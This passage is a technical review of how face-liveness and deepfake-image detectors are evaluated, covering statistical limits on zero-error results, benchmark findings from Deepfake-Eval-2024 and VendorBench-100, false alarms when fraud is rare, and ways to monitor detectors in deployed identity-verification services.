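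The images were secret, but public sources describe every attack artefact used in the test, so developers could have prepared for them. The evaluation therefore provides little evidence of how detectors handle entirely new attacks. Howard and colleagues note that it also did not examine the effects of lighting or automatic capture. *NIST's Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations* (Grother, 2025), an April presentation, still listed presentation attack detection among NIST's benchmarks, but the 2023 results are too old to show what current products can do.

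### What a result without errors can support

Several systems in the DHS tests missed no attacks at all, which does not mean that their true APCER is zero. The earlier calculation for honest selfies without a false alarm applies to attacks too. If a system catches all of n independent attacks, the highest APCER still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

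| Attacks, none missed | Highest plausible APCER |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,200 | 0.25% |

A detector that makes no errors on 300 attacks could still have a true APCER of about 1%. At that rate, a fraudster who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The limit is higher for each separate kind of attack. If the 300 attacks consist of six kinds with 50 attacks each, the APCER for any one kind could be as high as 5.8%. The 2024 DHS demonstration included more than 1,200 attacks. Divided evenly among three classes and two phones, that would be about 200 per combination, and a system that missed none of them could still have an APCER as high as 1.5% for that combination.

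Reusing the same artefact weakens the result further. Suppose a laboratory presents ten masks 30 times each, and each mask either always fools the system or never does. The laboratory has made only ten independent trials. If no mask succeeds, up to 26% of similar masks could still fool the system.

The same calculation applies to phones. If a system works well on three phones drawn at random from all models in use, up to 63% of models could still cause problems. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of models cause problems, the laboratory would have to test 59 randomly chosen phones and find no problems. Laboratories don't choose phones at random, so these limits are only a guide. Testing more people on the same three phones makes the results for those phones more precise but doesn't show how well the system works on other phones.

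A pass in good light is even weaker evidence of how a system performs in poor light. In the separate low-light study by Howard and colleagues, six of the seven systems that met the 3% limit in office light failed to meet it in the dark. For a passive system, a pass in the DHS demonstration therefore supports a claim only about the tested phones in good light, with the kinds of attack that DHS staged. To claim more, a vendor needs results from other phones and from dim rooms, with both honest users and attacks.

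## Evidence from deployed systems and images in circulation

Laboratory tests cover only the attacks and phones that researchers choose. Collections of images that people have shared avoid this limitation. They contain fakes from many unknown generators, and many of the images have passed through several apps. But they are mainly news and social-media images, not selfies or documents sent to a bank, so they provide only indirect evidence about fraud checks. Live systems do receive these selfies and documents, but their operators rarely know which ones were attacks.

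### Deepfake-Eval-2024

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes 1,975 still images, 767 real and 1,208 fake. They came from posts that X users had flagged as possibly manipulated, and from TrueMedia.org, a non-profit service where journalists and later the general public could check suspicious pictures. Chandra and colleagues kept only pictures with photorealistic faces. People often check a picture because they can't tell whether it is real, so both the real and the fake images are probably harder to classify than average.

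Seven people labelled the collection. They searched for each image's original source, consulted fact-checking organisations and looked for visible signs of generation, such as merged fingers or waxy skin. The team leader rechecked 269 images, and 9% of the labels differed. All the disagreements were about whether an image could be classified, and none were about whether it was real or fake. The team left out images it could not classify, so the collection may lack the most convincing fakes.

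The BPCERs of the two commercial models below follow from their published precision and recall:

| Detector | AUC on original test data | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | BPCER | APCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFD | 0.94 | 0.56 | 99% | 0.1% |
| DistilDIRE | 0.99 | 0.52 | 83% | 13% |
| NPR | 0.98 | 0.53 | 22% | 71% |
| Commercial model with the highest accuracy | – | 0.88 | about 4% | 21% |
| Commercial model with the highest AUC | – | 0.90 | about 1% | 29% |

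The three named detectors are free to download, and on these images they did little better than guessing. The commercial models were the versions available in December 2024, and their vendors had not seen the test images. None reached 90% accuracy, which Chandra and colleagues consider achievable because their labellers disagreed on fewer than 10% of the images. *Fit for Purpose?* reports a similar pattern for political deepfakes. Academic and government detectors stayed below an AUC of 0.75. Paid tools ranked images better but often accepted many fakes as real.

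Further training on 60% of the images helped little. On the remaining 40%, UFD and DistilDIRE each had an AUC of 0.56. For NPR, the paper gives an AUC of 0.73 in its main results and 0.55 in its supplement. The lower figure better fits the paper's text, which reports an average improvement of only 4.5% for the image detectors.

### New generators or compression

New generators cannot explain the false alarms, because they do not change how a detector scores a real photo. On its original test data, DistilDIRE had a precision of 99% and a recall of 98%, which implies a BPCER of about 1% if the classes were equal in size. On the circulating photos, its BPCER was 83%. The increase must come from differences between the real photos in the two tests, for example in compression, resolution, editing or subject. The way people chose the photos may also contribute.

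New generators, compression or both could explain the missed fakes, but Chandra and colleagues do not break down the image results by generator or compression. They found that the retrained detectors were 9% less accurate on images with added text, although such images accounted for only about 5% of the errors.

Other studies show that each cause can matter by itself. *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box* (2026) tested 23 pretrained detectors and found an average accuracy of 18% to 30% on recent commercial generators such as Midjourney v7. If these tests contained only fakes, APCER was 70% to 82%. In the Sumsub benchmark, JPEG compression alone lowered the AUC of BitMind's detector by 0.08 on the same face swaps.

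Researchers could separate the two causes by making fakes with an old and a new generator, posting them online, downloading them, and testing detectors on both the original and downloaded files. Suppose a detector misses 5% of the old generator's fakes before posting and 15% after, and 30% of the new generator's fakes before posting and 60% after. Of the total rise of 55 percentage points, posting alone accounts for 10, the new generator alone for 25, and the combination of the two for the remaining 20. The published results for circulating images do not allow this calculation.

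### Chameleon and the smaller losses of 2026

*A Sanity Check for AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) introduced Chameleon, a collection of images that annotators selected because they are hard for people to judge. All nine existing detectors the paper tested did much worse on it than on earlier benchmarks. According to Miyachi and Uys, the best published method reached an accuracy of about 65%. Chameleon contains 14,863 real and 11,170 generated images, so a detector that labelled every image real would score 57%.

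By 2026, scores were far higher. *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 1B* (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) lists published accuracies of 85.6%, 92.5% and 95.6% for three recent detectors and reports 97.4% for the paper's own. Detectors can therefore soon get better at catching images that fool people. But the images have been public since 2024, and some of these detectors were trained on material related to the benchmark, so part of the improvement may not carry over to new images.

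Selvarajan and colleagues work for Neural Defend, which sells the detector they tested. They also used OpenFake, a public collection of mainly political deepfakes with a core test set and a separate set of images from Reddit. Accuracy fell from 97.84% on the core set to 95.86% on the Reddit images, which means the share of wrong decisions nearly doubled, from 2.2% to 4.1%.

Most of the additional errors were missed fakes, while false alarms on real photos remained rare. Reddit's processing of real photos therefore seems to have caused this detector few errors. Compression or the choice of generator could still explain the missed fakes. On another benchmark, the detector missed 18% of the fakes from Adobe's Firefly Image 3 and none from several other generators.

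These results need independent confirmation. Neural Defend says it did not train the detector on the benchmarks, but according to the paper, this cannot be verified from the available material. The weights and training data are private, and nobody outside the company ran a blind test.

The small loss on Reddit images is also consistent with the large losses on Deepfake-Eval-2024, because the detectors and images differed. On the Deepfake-Eval-2024 images, Miyachi and Uys report an AUC of 0.915 for BitMind's 2026 detector. At this AUC, if the scores of real and fake images followed normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold with a BPCER of 1% would miss about 65% of the fakes.

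### Five commercial services in VendorBench-100

Deshmukh and colleagues tested five commercial services at their default thresholds. They chose the 79 fake and 21 real images by hand to cover difficult cases, including face swaps, stills from generated videos and photos edited with a phone's AI tools. The labels are based on each image's origin, which is only partly known for some fakes. Some fakes come from research datasets, so the images are not a sample of what circulates online.

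| Service | AUC | BPCER | APCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 0.98 | 14% | 1% |
| Reality Defender | 0.89 | 10% | 16% |
| TruthScan | 0.92 | 0% | 65% |
| Hive AI | 0.90 | 0% | 70% |
| Sightengine | 0.70 | 0% | 75% |

TruthScan and Hive AI ranked the images well but missed about two thirds of the fakes, so a lower threshold would probably have improved their results. With only 21 real images, the BPCERs are very uncertain. A service with no false alarms could still have a true BPCER of 13%, and Neural Defend's three false alarms are compatible with a true BPCER anywhere from about 3% to 36%.

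Seventy-eight of the images are at most 256 pixels on their longer side, which removes much of the fine detail. The test includes no larger versions of these images, so it can't show how many fakes the services missed because the images were small. Neural Defend's first place needs independent confirmation. The benchmark's first author, Sharayu N. Deshmukh, lists a university affiliation in the benchmark paper, but the same name appears among the Neural Defend employees who wrote the company's report.

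### Missing labels in live traffic

A company with a live system has far more relevant images than any of these collections, but it doesn't know whether most of them are genuine or attacks. If the detector accepts an attack, the company may learn of it only when a victim complains, or never. Honest users who are rejected often leave without complaining. Suppose a detector with a BPCER of 5% rejects 500 of 10,000 honest customers. If 50 of them complain and pass a manual check while the other 450 go elsewhere, the BPCER calculated from the company's records is 0.5%.

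Many companies review only the cases that their system flags, so they can measure how many flags are correct but not how many attacks the system missed. *Argo-Bench* (2026) illustrates the problem with a simulated delivery company, where the true answers are known. In half a year, the company's risk software warned 659 couriers and deactivated 203 of them, of whom 199 were thieves. Another 254 thieves were among the 456 couriers it left active. The deactivations were therefore 98% correct, but the software stopped only 44% of the thieves it had warned.

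An AI agent in the same simulation trained a new model on this history and measured an AUC of 0.93 against the recorded labels. This result mainly shows that the new model's output matches the old software's. The simulation covers courier accounts, not images, and theft is far more common in it than fraud is at a typical bank. But an image detector trained or tested on past decisions has the same weakness.

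### False alarms when fraud is rare

Even a good detector produces many false alarms if nearly all users are honest. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 submissions, of which 1% are attacks, and the detector catches 95% of the attacks. The table uses the BPCERs that the model fitted by Howard and colleagues gives for a typical system in office light and in low light:

| | BPCER 1.4% | BPCER 5.4% |
|---|---|---|
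| Attacks caught | 950 | 950 |
| False alarms among 99,000 honest users | 1,386 | 5,346 |
| All flagged submissions | 2,336 | 6,296 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 41% | 15% |

With the higher BPCER, staff have to review 2.7 times as many cases to find the same 950 attacks. They may also start to trust the flags less. The second column assumes that every customer is in poor light. If only a tenth are, BPCER is 1.8% and about 35% of the flags are correct.

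The share of correct flags can also fall because the detector deters fraud. In *Threat Domain Partitioning and Sorted Rejection Labeling*, Yeh, Lee and Pan give the example of a new detector that catches 950 attacks and raises 50 false alarms, so 95% of its flags are correct. Fraudsters then give up, and the detector catches only 50 attacks while still raising 50 false alarms. Half of its flags are now false, although its error rates have not changed. A company that looked only at the share of correct flags might withdraw a successful detector.

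The number of flags helps distinguish the two situations. In the bank's example, the share of correct flags would fall from 41% to 15% if BPCER rose to 5.4% or if the number of attacks dropped from 1,000 to about 260. The bank would see about 6,300 flags in the first case and about 1,640 in the second.

### Sorted-rejection labelling

Yeh, Lee and Pan work at Persona, an identity-verification company, and propose a cheaper way to set and test a threshold. Labelling a random sample is expensive because at a fraud rate of 0.1% staff have to label about 1,000 submissions to find one attack. Their method starts with the most suspicious submissions instead:

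1. The company chooses the largest share of submissions that it is willing to reject wrongly, for example 0.1%.
2. It runs the detector on a large sample of live submissions and sorts them by score, with the most suspicious at the top.
3. Staff label the submissions from the top down and count the honest ones.
4. They stop when the count reaches the limit, and the company places the threshold at that score.
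5. The company runs the detector at this threshold on a separate collection of known attacks and calculates the share it catches, overall and for each kind of attack.

For 100,000 submissions and a false-alarm limit of 0.1%, staff label images from the highest score down and stop when they have found 100 honest users. If 300 attacks score above that point, they label about 400 images instead of 100,000. This gives a fairly precise estimate of the false-alarm rate, with a 95% interval of about 0.08% to 0.12%. In an illustration by Yeh and colleagues, a detector with this limit catches just over 60% of attacks.

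The method assumes that staff can recognise an attack. If they count a convincing fake as an honest user, they stop too early and set the threshold too high. The detector then misses more attacks than necessary.

Yeh and colleagues also argue that honest users, unlike fraudsters, do not adapt to a detector, so the false-alarm rate should remain fairly stable. But honest users buy new phones and take selfies on dark evenings. A threshold set in June may be wrong in December, and the company would have to repeat the labelling to find out.

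A detector can also stay within an overall limit on false alarms while failing on one phone model, just as an average over all conditions in a stress test can hide a failure in one condition. The company can detect this at no extra cost by recording the phone model for each false alarm.

The collection of known attacks is the weakest part of the method. Persona builds it from attacks it has observed and sorts them into categories such as replays, physical replicas and generated images. The measured catch rate applies to that collection, not to the attacks fraudsters currently use. Nobody labels anything below the threshold, so the method does not estimate how much fraud gets through in live traffic.

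### Monitoring after release

Selvarajan and colleagues recommend that companies record the circumstances of each decision, review cases where staff and detector disagree, and regularly check the threshold on recent images. They did not test this proposal. Statistical drift tests can detect changes in incoming images, but measuring the detector's error rate requires labelled images.

Random audits supply some of them. In the example with a BPCER of 1.4%, the bank can estimate that rate by checking a random 300 of the 2,336 flagged submissions. If 59% of the 300 turn out to be honest, the 95% interval for BPCER is about 1.3% to 1.5%. The bank has to contact the people who made these submissions before the honest ones go elsewhere.

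Missed attacks are much harder to find. The bank accepts 97,664 submissions, of which 50 are attacks. A random audit of 1,000 accepted submissions has a 60% chance of finding none of them. The bank would need to audit about 5,900 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Auditing the more suspicious images at a higher rate helps estimate how many attacks the detector missed. Suppose 40 of the 50 missed attacks are among the 5,000 accepted submissions with the highest scores. A random check of 1,000 of those submissions would find about eight attacks, and multiplying by five gives an estimate of 40. The other ten, which the detector accepted with confidence, would remain hard to find.

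A bank can monitor differences between phones and light levels without labels, because most changes in the share of flagged submissions come from honest users. With the error rates above, 1,000 submissions from a new phone would produce about 23 flags if BPCER is 1.4% and about 63 if it is 5.4%, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Staff would still have to check some of the flags, since fraudsters might also have started to use that phone. To compare light levels, the bank can group selfies by brightness or by the exposure data in the file.

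Test submissions have known labels. Staff can send genuine selfies and staged attacks through the live app, so that the images go through the same compression and cropping as customers' images. If the detector normally misses 5% of staged attacks, sending 50 a week would produce two or three misses on average, and ten in one week would be a clear warning. But staff know only some kinds of attack, and their phones and rooms may differ from those of customers. The bank also has to keep these submissions out of its fraud statistics and training data.

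Before a new model makes any decisions, the bank can run it silently alongside the old one and label only the submissions on which they disagree. Suppose there are 1,200 of these among 100,000 submissions:

| | Flagged only by the old model | Flagged only by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Honest users | 900 | 200 |
| Attacks | 30 | 70 |

The new model raises 700 fewer false alarms and catches 40 more attacks. The bank does not need to label the other 98,800 submissions for this comparison, because both models treat them the same way. The bank still does not know how many attacks both models miss.

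A silent trial cannot show how fraudsters will react, so the next step is to use the new model's decisions for a small random share of users, such as 1%, and increase the share gradually. Comparing the two groups over the same period avoids confusing the new model's effect with a change of season or a drop in fraud. The bank should assign each person or device permanently to one model, because otherwise an attacker could keep trying until the weaker model handles the submission.

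### Documented recoveries

There is little public evidence that such measures work in practice. The clearest documented improvement comes from BitMind, which retrains its detector on a constant supply of new fakes from an open competition. Miyachi and Uys tested successive versions on a fixed set of images from generators that an early version had not been trained on. The AUC rose from 0.842 for a November version to 0.902 for a later one.

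This recovery was from an attack shift on a benchmark, not from a change of phone or light in a live service. The later versions may have learned from some of these generators, so the result supports frequent retraining but is weak evidence of how well one fixed detector handles new fakes. BitMind's detector also remains weak at a strict threshold. On the Deepfake-Eval-2024 videos, it had an AUC of 0.822 but caught only 24% of the fakes at a BPCER of 1%.

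Persona says its labelling method substantially reduced labelling costs and made its test results more consistent on real fraud systems, but its public summary gives no figures for either claim. Banks and insurers rarely seem to publish error rates from before and after a change such as a new phone, a new app or darker selfies in winter.
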